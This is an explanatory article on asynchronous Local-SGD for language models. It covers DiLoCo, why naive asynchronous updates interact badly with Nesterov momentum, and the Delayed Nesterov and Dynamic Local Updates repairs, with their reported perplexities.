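# Asynchronous Local-SGD for language models: the 2024 paper by Bo Liu, Arthur Douillard and colleagues, and what followed

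## Local-SGD, DiLoCo and the cost of waiting for slow machines (to 2023)

Asynchronous Local-SGD trains one neural network on several machines that run at different speeds. Each machine trains its own copy of the network for a while, sends the result to a central server, and continues from whatever the server then holds, without waiting for the other machines. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, tested this on language models at Google DeepMind and found that a straightforward version learned worse than the version that waits. Google researchers later built a large training system with the same aim, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

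SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure for training nearly all neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, of which a language model can have billions. At each step the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the prediction error (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

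### An exchange at every step

Training a large model on one machine is far too slow, so engineers copy the weights onto many machines. A worker is a machine or group of machines that trains its own copy of the model. In data-parallel training, each worker computes a gradient on a different batch, and the workers average their gradients before updating their weights. They all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't change the mathematics of training, since a step with k workers gives the same result as one machine taking a step on a batch k times as large.

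The drawback is the amount of data the machines must exchange. A gradient holds one number per weight, so a model with a billion weights has a billion numbers to average at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, put the usual interval between exchanges at a few hundred milliseconds. The machines therefore normally sit in one place, connected by high-bandwidth cables.

The average also has to wait for the last gradient. Workers that hold up the others are called stragglers, and they occur even when all the machines are nominally alike. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2016) reports a run with 100 workers in which the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the last one did so in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang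 and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs of a single type. They simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers, and concluded that stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Broken hardware explained little of the slowdown. Uneven division of the work and pauses while the software freed memory explained much more. Because these jobs also split the model itself across machines, not all of the lost time came from the data-parallel exchange. Mixing old and new chips adds a difference in speed that tuning the software can't remove.

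### Local-SGD

Local-SGD makes workers communicate less often. Each worker takes H steps alone before the workers average their weights. Setting H to 1 is equivalent to data-parallel training. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that, for a fixed number of workers, H can grow with the square root of the length of the run without slowing convergence in the long term. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such losses, so the result is at most a guide to how they will train.

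The evidence that Local-SGD works for neural networks came from experiments. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed much the same method, which they named Federated Averaging, to train on mobile phones without collecting the owners' data. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than SGD that communicates at every step.

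Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with networks trained on handwritten digits. Two networks that started from different random weights gave a bad average, but when two started from the same weights and trained on different data, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. So in Local-SGD, all workers begin every round by copying the same shared weights.

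Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, then rewrote the averaging step in a way that opened it up to other update rules. Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵢ the weights that worker i ends with. Then

(1/k) Σ θᵢ = θ − (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

The right-hand side has the form of an SGD step with a learning rate of 1, in which the difference

δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

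stands where the gradient would be. This difference, the weights a worker started from minus the weights it ended with, is the pseudo-gradient. Nobody obtained it by differentiating a loss, but the server can treat it as if somebody had. And once it does, there is no particular reason to stick to a learning rate of 1, or to SGD. Training now has an inner optimizer, the rule each worker uses for its own steps, and an outer optimizer, the rule the server uses to change the shared model.

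### DiLoCo

DiLoCo (for Distributed Low-Communication training) is one choice of the two optimizers, made for language models. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual one for such models, which adapts the step size separately for each weight. The outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the shared weights θ to all k workers. Each worker has its own portion of the training data.
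2. Each worker takes H steps with AdamW, with no communication, and arrives at θᵢ.
3. Each worker sends back its pseudo-gradient δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. When all k pseudo-gradients are in, the server averages them: Δ = (δ₁ + … + δₖ)/k.
5. The server feeds Δ to the outer optimizer, which produces the new shared weights, and the next round starts.

Momentum is a running, decaying sum of past updates that the optimizer adds to the current one. Write m for the momentum, g for the newest gradient (here the average Δ), β for the decay factor and ε for the outer learning rate. In the form Liu and colleagues use, the Nesterov update is

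m′ = βm + g

θ′ = θ − ε(β²m + (1 + β)g)

Ordinary momentum would subtract ε(βm + g) instead. With β = 0.9, the ordinary rule multiplies the old momentum by 0.9 and the newest gradient by 1, while Nesterov's variant multiplies them by 0.81 and 1.9, giving the newest gradient more weight.

Douillard and colleagues settled on β = 0.9 and ε = 0.7. The momentum m starts at zero, so in the first round the server moves the model by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the average pseudo-gradient g. If the workers kept returning the same g, the momentum would climb towards g/(1 − β), which is 10g, and the server's step towards 7g. When successive rounds agree, the shared model therefore moves several times as far as the workers did. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain SGD and Adam (the optimizer from which AdamW derives) on the server, and both did worse.

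Their main experiment trained a transformer with 150 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They first trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then across eight workers for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction error per token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Exchange between workers | Time | Compute and data | Perplexity |
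|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, normal batch | none | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, 8× batch | every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× as many steps | none | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data-parallel training at equal time and equal compute while communicating 500 times less. However, the last row shows that the same compute, spent one step after another on a single worker, gave a better model still. Both parallel methods therefore waste some of their compute, and data-parallel training with a batch eight times the normal size is not a very strong baseline. Increasing the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding workers beyond eight helped little, with 64 workers reaching a perplexity of 14.96. The largest model had 400 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the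 size of the leading models at the time. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) later studied scaling laws for DiLoCo.

### What the wait costs

The weak point is step 4 of the round, where the server must wait for all k pseudo-gradients. Long rounds help with brief slowdowns, which tend to even out over hundreds of steps, but not with a worker that is always slower than the rest.

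In this example, four workers run at 4, 3, 2 and 1 steps per second, and communication takes no time. H is 50, the default in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

| Speed (steps per second) | Time for 50 steps | Idle time per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 s | 37.5 s |
| 3 | 16.7 s | 33.3 s |
| 2 | 25 s | 25 s |
| 1 | 50 s | 0 s |

The round lasts 50 seconds, and the fastest worker sits idle for 37.5 of them. Together the four workers complete 200 steps, when they could have completed 500 without waiting. An extra machine can even slow synchronous training down. Without the slowest worker, the other three would finish a round of 150 steps in 25 seconds, which is 6 steps per second instead of 4.

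Douillard and colleagues listed the assumption of equally fast workers among DiLoCo's limitations and proposed an asynchronous version as future work. When they randomly discarded half of all pseudo-gradients and let the affected workers continue from their own weights, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. This was encouraging, but all the workers ran at the same speed, so the test measured the effect of lost messages, not slow machines.

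Some methods shorten the wait while keeping training synchronous. Chen and colleagues added a few backup workers and had the server proceed without the last gradients to arrive. They estimated that with 100 machines, it was best to wait for 96. This suits random delays, but if the same machine is always last, the server discards its work every time. Another option is to give slow workers fewer steps per round, an idea that Liu and colleagues adopted in 2024 as Dynamic Local Updates.

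### Updating without waiting

The asynchronous alternative drops step 4. The server applies each pseudo-gradient as soon as it arrives and sends the current weights back to that worker, which immediately starts again. In the example, the four workers deliver ten updates in 50 seconds, covering all 500 steps.

What they deliver, however, is partly out of date. Follow the slowest worker:

1. At 0 seconds it copies the shared weights, call them version 0, and begins its 50 steps.
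2. Between 12.5 and 37.5 seconds the three faster workers return six updates. The server applies each one, and the shared model is now at version 6.
3. At 50 seconds the slow worker returns its pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between version 0 and the weights it ended with. The server subtracts it from version 6.

An update's staleness is the number of times the shared model changes between the worker's start and the update's arrival. Here it is six, assuming that when all four workers finish at 50 seconds, the server handles the slow one first. The slow worker found a direction that improved version 0. By version 6, the other workers may already have moved the model that way, or moved it somewhere else, where that direction no longer helps.

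Chen and colleagues measured how old gradients affect test error by deliberately feeding them to a small digit-recognition network. The error was 0.36% at best, 0.47% when the gradients were 20 updates old on average, and 0.79% when they were 50 updates old. Training became unstable above about 15 updates. These figures don't apply directly to DiLoCo, because each late gradient in the experiment came from a single batch, whereas a late pseudo-gradient combines the changes from dozens or hundreds of steps.

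Liu and colleagues had three earlier lines of work on asynchronous training to draw on. In *HOGWILD!*, by Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011), the processors of one computer write to shared weights without locks, at the risk of overwriting one another. The method comes with a proof for sparse problems, in which each update touches only a few weights and collisions are rare, but updates to a neural network generally touch nearly all of them. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, nevertheless trained neural networks asynchronously, on clusters of thousands of machines. Their parameter server, a central store of the weights spread over many machines, handed out current weights and applied each gradient as it came in. They admitted that there was little theory to show this was safe, but found that it worked remarkably well in practice. One of them, Marc'Aurelio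 Ranzato, went on to co-author both DiLoCo and the 2024 paper. Chen and colleagues, also at Google, later got better accuracy from synchronous training with backup workers, and Lin and colleagues report that worries about accuracy still keep asynchronous SGD from wide use. A compromise between synchronous and asynchronous training came from federated learning, the training on phones for which McMahan and colleagues had devised their averaging. In FedBuff, which Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, phones never wait for one another, but the server collects K updates in a buffer, typically ten, before it changes the model. Because the model changes less often, updates are less stale, and the worst-case staleness falls by about a factor of K. The phones in FedBuff took plain SGD steps, though, so it was still unclear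 how well a buffer would work with AdamW on the workers and Nesterov momentum on the server.

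## Why asynchronous DiLoCo learned worse: the diagnosis of January 2024

Bo Liu of the University of Texas at Austin carried out the 2024 study as an intern at Google DeepMind. Arthur Douillard, first author of the DiLoCo paper, was third of the study's eight authors. Liu and colleagues called the work an "initial study" on DeepMind's website. They later presented it at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, where Douillard and colleagues also had a poster on synchronous DiLoCo.

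Liu and colleagues compared DiLoCo with naive asynchronous DiLoCo, which differs only in that workers don't wait for each other. They mainly compared perplexity after the same total number of local steps. This isolates how much the model learns from each step and ignores the time that asynchronous training saves.

### The test bench

If each worker in asynchronous training kept its own portion of the data (a shard), the model would train too much on the fast workers' shards and too little on the slow workers'. Liu and colleagues' server therefore draws a new shard whenever a worker becomes free. It subtracts each shard's share of the training so far from its share of the data and draws with a probability proportional to the difference, leaving out shards that are ahead. Suppose four equal shards have received 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the training. The third is 5 percentage points short of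 its 25% and the fourth is 15 points short, so the server picks the fourth shard three times out of four.

The workers' learning rate is also hard to schedule. It normally rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve until the last step, but when workers run at different speeds, nobody knows in advance how many steps each shard will get. Liu and colleagues gave each shard its own schedule and kept the minimum rate slightly above zero, so that training on a shard could still contribute if it ran past its planned end.

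They also added a grace period, a short wait after a worker finishes. If worker B finishes during worker A's grace period, the server applies both updates and then sends both workers the same new weights. Otherwise, A starts again alone when the period ends. Without the wait, A would start again just before B's update changed the model.

Liu and colleagues used a simulated clock to make the experiments repeatable, and all the training times in the study come from it. They assigned each worker a training time based on measurements of real devices, and the program processed the updates in the resulting order. As a check, they made the asynchronous program imitate synchronous training.

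The main experiments used a transformer with 20 million weights and text from C4. Liu and colleagues first trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, which brought it to a perplexity of 61.64. Four workers of unequal speed then took 256,000 steps between them, in rounds of 50, so the server received 5,120 pseudo-gradients. They trained the model in the ordinary way first because earlier research had found Local-SGD less efficient on an untrained model, although Douillard and colleagues had made it work without this initial training. The results therefore concern the later part of training.

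### With and without outer momentum

Liu and colleagues first checked whether asynchronous training simply needed different optimizers. They tested six pairs of worker and server optimizers, tuning each pair separately. They paired SGD on the workers with either Nesterov momentum or Adam on the server. They paired AdamW on the workers with plain SGD, SGD with ordinary momentum, Nesterov momentum or Adam on the server.

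DiLoCo's own pair of optimizers, AdamW on the workers and Nesterov momentum on the server, performed best, but replacing Nesterov momentum with plain SGD worked almost as well. In synchronous training, Nesterov momentum had clearly beaten plain SGD, so momentum was helping much less in asynchronous training than it should have. Adam on the server did worse. Liu and colleagues suggested that this may be because Adam rescales each update and pseudo-gradients are larger than ordinary gradients.

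They then ran the two most informative pairs both synchronously and asynchronously. From best to worst, the final perplexities ranked as follows:

1. synchronous, with Nesterov momentum
2. asynchronous, with Nesterov momentum
3. asynchronous, with plain SGD on the server
4. synchronous, with plain SGD on the server

Asynchronous training does better than synchronous training when neither uses outer momentum. Adding outer momentum improves both, but it helps synchronous training so much more that the order reverses. Late updates therefore can't be harmful in every setting. Liu and colleagues reproduced the reversal on a toy problem, in which a small network classifies artificial data points, and released the code.

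Larger steps may partly explain why asynchronous training beat synchronous training when neither used momentum. A synchronous server applies the average of four pseudo-gradients, whereas an asynchronous server applies all four in full, so at the same outer learning rate it can move the model up to four times as far. The highest outer learning rate Liu and colleagues list is 0.7. According to the theory in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025), the best value is sometimes above 1, so synchronous training with plain SGD may have been taking steps that were too short.

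An older result suggests another explanation. Mitliagkas and Zhang (2016), in *Asynchrony begets Momentum, with an Application to Deep Learning*, showed that under a standard model of waiting times, asynchronous SGD behaves as if the optimizer had extra momentum. In their image-recognition experiments, this implicit momentum increased with asynchrony, and they proposed counteracting it with a negative momentum setting. If the same happens in Local-SGD, asynchronous training has some momentum even when the server uses none, and too much when the server adds its own. That would fit both halves of the reversal. But Mitliagkas and Zhang studied workers that send ordinary gradients, not the result of 50 AdamW steps, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the idea.

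### Equally fast workers

The obvious suspect was staleness. To reduce it as far as possible, Liu and colleagues gave all four workers the same speed. The workers now start together from the same weights and finish together. The only difference from synchronous DiLoCo is that the server applies the four pseudo-gradients one after another, not as a single average. (The caption of the plot calls these devices "heterogeneous", but the text makes clear that they were equal.)

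Naive asynchronous DiLoCo still finished at a higher perplexity than the synchronous version, 44.27 against 41.35. It also finished at 44.27 with the most uneven set of workers.

When four workers restart immediately, every change to the shared model falls within one round of each of the other three, so the average staleness is three whatever the workers' speeds, though the grace period lowers it somewhat. In the equal-speed test, the four updates had a staleness of 0, 1, 2 and 3, or 1.5 on average. The test therefore removed up to half of the staleness, along with the very late updates from slow workers, but the model learned no better.

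Staleness can still do serious damage at other settings. In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, Shah and Sun (2026) trained a model with 25 million weights using DiLoCo's published outer settings, but delayed its updates by a fixed number of rounds. The final loss rose from 8.04 without delay to 85.4 with a delay of four rounds, far worse than the 10.83 a model would score by guessing at random. These runs were very short, with 200 rounds of eight steps, and even the undelayed model had learned little. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss staleness based on the equal-speed test alone.

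### One average or four updates in a row

Liu and colleagues explained the equal-speed result with a small calculation. Suppose all four workers return the same pseudo-gradient g. Their average is also g, so a synchronous server takes one Nesterov step with g. This step moves the model by ε(β²m + (1 + β)g) and changes the momentum from m to βm + g.

The naive asynchronous server takes this step four times. Each time, the momentum decays by a factor of β and gains another g:

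- after one update: βm + g
- after two: β²m + (1 + β)g
- after three: β³m + (1 + β + β²)g
- after four: β⁴m + (1 + β + β² + β³)g

The model's total movement is the sum of the four steps. Each step contributes (1 + β)g, plus β² times the momentum at its start. The starting momenta are m and the first three lines of the list, which add up to

(1 + β + β² + β³)m + (3 + 2β + β²)g

Multiplying this by β² and adding 4(1 + β)g gives the formula in the paper:

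θ′ = θ − ε[β²(1 + β + β² + β³)m + (4 + 4β + 3β² + 2β³ + β⁴)g]

With β = 0.9, the two servers compare as follows. The last row shows the asynchronous server with a quarter of the learning rate.

| Server | Movement of the model | Momentum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged step | ε(0.81m + 1.9g) | 0.9m + g |
| Four steps in a row | ε(2.79m + 12.14g) | 0.66m + 3.44g |
| Four steps in a row at ε/4 | ε(0.70m + 3.04g) | 0.66m + 3.44g |

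Four steps in a row move the model too far and also make the old momentum decay faster. Liu and colleagues remarked that simply lowering the learning rate can't correct this. The table shows that the two weights are too large by different factors, 3.4 for old momentum and 6.4 for the new pseudo-gradient, so no single reduction fixes both. Dividing ε by 6.4 corrects the weight on the new pseudo-gradient but leaves the weight on old momentum at 0.44 instead of 0.81. Dividing it by 3.4 corrects the weight on old momentum but leaves the weight on the new pseudo-gradient at 3.53 instead of 1.9.

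A lower learning rate does work in one case, when the workers have returned the same g for so long that the momentum has settled at 10g. The averaged step then moves the model by ε(8.1 + 1.9)g = 10εg, and the four sequential steps move it by ε(27.86 + 12.14)g = 40εg, four times as far. Using a quarter of the learning rate for the sequential steps removes the difference. Dividing every pseudo-gradient by four, as averaging does, has the same effect, because it also divides the momentum they build up by four. The part of the mismatch that no learning rate can remove therefore comes from how the momentum responds when the pseudo-gradients change.

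Suppose that after this long steady stretch the workers start returning −g. The synchronous model keeps moving in the old direction for five more rounds and reverses in the sixth, while the asynchronous model, with a quarter of the learning rate, reverses in the second.

Turning quickly can be a disadvantage because real pseudo-gradients are noisy, and momentum is used largely to average out that noise. With β = 0.9, momentum draws mainly on the last ten updates. With four workers, those updates contain 40 pseudo-gradients from ten rounds on a synchronous server, but only ten pseudo-gradients, or two and a half rounds' worth, on an asynchronous one. One could lengthen the asynchronous server's memory by raising β to 0.974, the fourth root of 0.9, and lowering the learning rate further. Liu and colleagues list no other value of β among the hyperparameters they tried, so it is unclear how much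 of the gap such tuning would have closed.

Later experiments confirm that the published learning rate is too high for the naive method. Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Look-Ahead for Asynchronous Distributed Low-Communication Training*, note that the released toy code uses an outer learning rate of 0.07 for naive asynchronous DiLoCo and 0.7 for synchronous DiLoCo. When they trained a language model with 90 million weights, they too had to use 0.07, because the naive method was unstable at higher rates. This is a tenfold cut, whereas a fourfold cut would match the synchronous step size once momentum has settled. At 0.07, the model with settled momentum would move 0.07 × 40g = 2.8g per round, which is 40% of the 7g it moves in synchronous training.

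The problem also affects larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports tests on uneven hardware in which a model with 2 billion weights scored lower when the server usually merged one worker at a time. The model's scores recovered when the server waited briefly so that it could merge several workers at once.

The calculation explains one mechanism well, but it assumes identical pseudo-gradients, which real workers never return. Liu and colleagues wrote that the precise cause remained unclear. More than a year later, in *HALoS*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) still described the role of momentum and the effect of staleness in asynchronous training as poorly understood.

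### Borrowed fixes

Liu and colleagues tried four fixes from earlier research before designing their own. They tested all four with AdamW on the workers and Nesterov momentum on the server.

One was to give old updates less weight. The server multiplies each pseudo-gradient by (1 + staleness)^−0.5, so a fresh one gets full weight and one with a staleness of three gets half. This helped only marginally. In the equal-speed case, the four updates would get weights of 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5. These add up to 2.78, so the server would still apply the equivalent of nearly three pseudo-gradients where the synchronous server applies one average. It would also still update the momentum four times. Shah and Sun later similarly concluded that the weight falls too slowly with staleness to close the gap.

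Adding a cutoff, so that the server also discarded any update with a staleness above 10, made little difference. With only four workers, few updates are that old. If the workers run at 4, 3, 2 and 1 steps per second, the slowest one's updates have a staleness of at most nine, so the server would discard nothing. With a larger spread of speeds, the server would discard updates from the slowest workers and waste their computation.

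Delay compensation is more ambitious, since it tries to correct the old update. If a worker computed its gradient at the weights θ_old and the model has since moved to θ_new, a first-order Taylor approximation estimates what the gradient would be now:

g(θ_new) ≈ g(θ_old) + ∇g(θ_old)(θ_new − θ_old)

Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with 20 million weights, this matrix has 20 million rows and 20 million columns, so it is too large to compute. The method instead uses λ times the square of each gradient component, where λ is a constant to tune. The corrected gradient is g + λg²(θ_new − θ_old), calculated separately for each weight.

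This didn't help much either. Liu and colleagues took the failure to show how much asynchronous Local-SGD differs from ordinary asynchronous SGD, for which other researchers had designed the method. The method uses the squared gradient in place of the second derivatives, which can work because the two are statistically related for losses such as a language model's prediction error. A pseudo-gradient has no such relation to the second derivatives, because it is the distance the weights travelled in 50 AdamW steps, and AdamW adjusts the length of those steps regardless of how large the gradients are.

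The fourth fix was the buffer from FedBuff, with a Nesterov step on the average of the buffered updates each time it filled. This closed much of the gap, as the calculation predicted, because with four equally fast workers and a buffer of four the method is identical to synchronous DiLoCo. With uneven workers it was unstable early in training, and like the other three fixes it never matched synchronous DiLoCo. The shared model also doesn't change while the buffer fills, so a fast worker that returns in the meantime gets the same weights it started from, without the progress it has just made.

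## Delayed Nesterov and Dynamic Local Updates: how the two repairs work and what they achieved

Delayed Nesterov (DN) keeps the buffer but updates the shared model while the buffer fills. Liu and colleagues had found that a buffer closed much of the gap to synchronous DiLoCo, and that asynchronous training beat synchronous training when neither used outer momentum. They therefore designed DN so that the server applies each pseudo-gradient on arrival with plain SGD and adds momentum only on every Nth arrival. Their second repair, Dynamic Local Updates (DyLU), gives slower workers fewer steps so that all workers finish at about the same time.

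### Delayed Nesterov, step by step

The server holds the shared weights θ, the momentum m and a buffer Δ, which starts at zero. In the default version, it handles an arriving pseudo-gradient g like this:

1. It adds g to Δ.
2. On the first N − 1 arrivals of each group of N, it moves the weights by g's share of an average, θ′ = θ − εg/N, and leaves m unchanged.
3. On the Nth arrival, it first updates the momentum from the buffer's average, m′ = βm + Δ/N. It then sets θ′ = θ − ε(βm′ + g/N) and empties the buffer.

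Take N = 4 and β = 0.9, and let ḡ be the average of the four pseudo-gradients. The first three arrivals move the model by ε(g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/4. On the fourth, the momentum becomes 0.9m + ḡ, and the model moves by another ε(0.81m + 0.9ḡ + g₄/4). The four shares add up to ḡ, so the total movement is

ε(0.81m + 1.9ḡ)

This is exactly one Nesterov step with ḡ. The naive server's total for four identical pseudo-gradients was ε(2.79m + 12.14g). DN also restores the longer memory of synchronous DiLoCo, because the old momentum decays once every four arrivals instead of at every arrival.

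The total is the same for any four pseudo-gradients, but ḡ matches the average a synchronous server would have computed only if the four workers started from the same weights. Equally fast workers do, since they start and finish together, and in that case DN is synchronous DiLoCo. When the workers run at 4, 3, 2 and 1 steps per second and take 50 steps per update, the first four arrivals include two from the fastest worker and none from the slowest. The fastest worker's second pseudo-gradient also starts from weights that its first one has already changed. The slowest worker's update arrives in a later group, several versions out of date, and DN doesn't correct that staleness, although it keeps the size of the server's step right.

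A plain buffer with Nesterov momentum takes the same total step per N arrivals as Delayed Nesterov. The two rules differ only in the weights that a worker receives if it restarts partway through a group, and the difference is often small. For example, if the workers have returned the same pseudo-gradient g for so long that the momentum has settled at 10g, each of the first three arrivals in a group of four makes 2.5% of the group's total movement, and the fourth makes 92.5%. With noisier pseudo-gradients the momentum is smaller, so more of the movement happens before the last arrival.

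Liu and colleagues included a parameter c, between 0 and 1/N, that releases some of the momentum sooner. On the first N − 1 arrivals the server adds cβm to the step, and on the Nth it uses only the fraction 1 − cN + c of βm′. The default, c = 0, gives the rule above. With c = 1/4 and N = 4, each arrival in the settled example makes a quarter of the movement. Liu and colleagues remarked that c makes no difference when the workers are equally fast, but under their update rule this is true only once the momentum has settled. At c = 0.1 the total movement over four arrivals is ε(0.837m + 1.63ḡ), because the momentum released early doesn't yet contain the newest pseudo-gradients.

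They compared c = 0 with c = 0.1 in five settings with very uneven workers. Perplexity differed by at most 0.16, and c = 0 did better in four of the five. They saw no significant difference and kept 0 as the default.

### Dynamic Local Updates

DyLU deals with the uneven finishing times. A worker with speed v takes

⌊H · v/v_max⌋

steps per round, where v_max is the speed of the fastest worker, H is the number of steps that worker takes, and the brackets mean rounding down. Liu and colleagues assumed that the speeds are known in advance, but one can also measure them during training. With H = 50, the four workers of the example get these rounds:

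| Speed (steps per second) | Steps per round | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 12.5 s |
| 3 | 37 | 12.3 s |
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 s |
| 1 | 12 | 12 s |

Together they complete 124 steps in 12.5 seconds, or 9.9 steps per second. Synchronous DiLoCo managed 4, and the maximum is 10.

Because of the rounding, the finishing times still differ by up to half a second. If every worker restarted as soon as it finished, the slowest would gain half a second on the fastest in each round and be a whole round ahead after 25 rounds. A grace period of at least half a second prevents this, since the server can then apply all four updates before any worker restarts. Liu and colleagues didn't specify how long their grace period was. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) noted this in *GeoMesh*, where they reimplemented the method and set the grace period to the time the slowest worker needs for one step, which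 would be one second in this example.

With a grace period of that length and N = 4, every group contains one update from each worker, and all the workers restart from the same weights. DN and DyLU together then amount to synchronous DiLoCo with unequal numbers of steps. They differ from it mainly when a worker is unexpectedly late, because the others can carry on without it. The shared restart may also be why c hardly mattered in the tests, because no worker picks up the weights from the middle of a group.

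If the grace period is too short to bring the workers together, DyLU evens out staleness across workers without lowering the average. In a five-worker experiment in *HeLoCo* (2026), DyLU brought each worker's share of the updates to between 19% and 22%. The average staleness was about four, which is the average for any five workers that restart immediately, whatever their speeds.

DyLU also requires more communication. A round in the example averages 31 steps instead of 50, so 256,000 steps would require about 8,260 pseudo-gradients instead of 5,120. Shin and colleagues avoid this in their synchronous method by fixing the total number of steps per round and dividing them among the workers in proportion to speed. The four workers here would take 80, 60, 40 and 20 steps, each in 20 seconds.

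### Final perplexities

Liu and colleagues first varied how uneven the four workers were, using the model with 20 million weights. Synchronous DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 41.35, and a single worker with a batch four times the normal size reached 42.47. Neither figure depends on the workers' speeds, because the comparison is by number of steps and not by time. The asynchronous methods finished as follows:

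| Worker speeds | Naive asynchronous DiLoCo | DN + DyLU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44.27 | 41.27 |
| Slightly uneven | 44.38 | 41.27 |
| Moderately uneven | 44.29 | 41.09 |
| Very uneven | 44.27 | 41.13 |

The naive method performed worse than even the single worker with the large batch, and with some groups of workers its perplexity oscillated during training. An unsuitable learning rate is probably not the main reason, because Liu and colleagues tried outer learning rates as low as 0.03, below the 0.07 that Ajanthan and colleagues later needed.

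When workers have equal speeds, DyLU gives each one 50 steps and changes nothing, so the whole improvement from 44.27 to 41.27 is due to DN. This is a modest achievement, because DN is the same algorithm as DiLoCo in this case. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining difference of 0.08 from DiLoCo to numerical error.

That figure helps in judging the other results, because the tables give one value per setting and no spread over repeated runs. With very uneven workers, DN with DyLU beat DiLoCo by 0.22, or about half a percent, so the two methods are best treated as level. DyLU's shorter rounds may have contributed to the gap, as DiLoCo tends to do slightly better when workers exchange updates more often.

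Each repair's contribution is harder to judge when the workers were uneven, because all the reported results for uneven workers use both. Liu and colleagues also tested the plain buffer, but without DyLU to match the workers' finishing times. The buffer takes the same total step as DN, so it might have done about as well with DyLU.

They then increased the number of workers, keeping the speeds uneven:

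| Method (20 million weights) | 4 workers | 8 workers | 16 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, batch 4, 8 or 16 times as large | 42.47 | 41.28 | 40.60 |
| Synchronous DiLoCo | 41.35 | 41.23 | 41.25 |
| Naive asynchronous DiLoCo | 44.27 | 44.23 | 44.23 |
| DN + DyLU | 41.13 | 41.02 | 40.98 |

Going from 4 to 16 workers improved DN with DyLU by only 0.15, while the large-batch method, which is ordinary data-parallel training, improved by 1.87. With 16 workers, the large-batch method now learned more per step than any form of DiLoCo. But it would have to exchange gradients at every step, so DiLoCo could still be the better choice when connections between machines are slow. Douillard and colleagues had already found little benefit beyond eight workers in synchronous DiLoCo, which suggests that asynchrony isn't the cause of the small gain.

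The value of N in the 16-worker runs is uncertain. DN needs N = 16 to reproduce a synchronous step with 16 workers, and Liu and colleagues list 4, 8 and 16 among the values they tried. But they also tested c = 0.1 with 16 workers, and c must not exceed 1/N. If they kept to that limit, N was at most 10 in that test.

The last comparison used four very uneven workers and three model sizes:

| Method | 20 million weights | 60 million | 150 million |
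|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, 4× batch | 42.47 | 24.80 | 17.47 |
| Synchronous DiLoCo | 41.35 | 24.55 | 17.23 |
| Naive asynchronous DiLoCo | 44.27 | 25.64 | 18.08 |
| DN + DyLU | 41.13 | 24.53 | 17.26 |

DN with DyLU performed about as well as DiLoCo at every size. It was slightly ahead at 20 million weights, but DiLoCo led by 0.03 at 150 million. Shin and colleagues later trained a model of that size on real GPUs and found the combination clearly worse than DiLoCo.

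The naive asynchronous method's perplexity was 7.1% higher than synchronous DiLoCo's at 20 million weights, 4.4% higher at 60 million and 4.9% higher at 150 million. Liu and colleagues concluded that the gap doesn't shrink as models grow, but these results support that only in part. The models also differed in shape. The smallest had six layers, the middle one had three much wider layers, and the largest had twelve layers of that greater width. Three such models are too few to establish a trend or predict the gap at billions of weights.

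### Training time

Liu and colleagues also plotted perplexity against simulated time, and DN with DyLU reached a given perplexity much sooner than DiLoCo. The time saved depends on the speeds they assigned to the workers.

In the example, synchronous DiLoCo runs at 4 steps per second and would need 17.8 hours for 256,000 steps, while DN with DyLU runs at 9.9 steps per second and would need 7.2 hours. This calculation leaves out communication, which takes time on a real network and happens more often under DyLU. Most of the saving comes from DyLU making workers' rounds take about the same time, so a synchronous server could get that part too by giving slow workers fewer steps.

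### What remained unexplained

Liu and colleagues listed three limitations. They didn't know the precise cause of the trouble with momentum, they couldn't explain why Local-SGD helps less as the number of workers grows, and they had no proof that DN with DyLU converges.

Liu and colleagues released a toy problem that runs in a browser notebook to help others study the trouble with momentum. Its data points come from clusters made up of smaller bell-shaped clusters. Researchers can use it to try a new server rule without training a language model, although a rule that works there may still fail on text.

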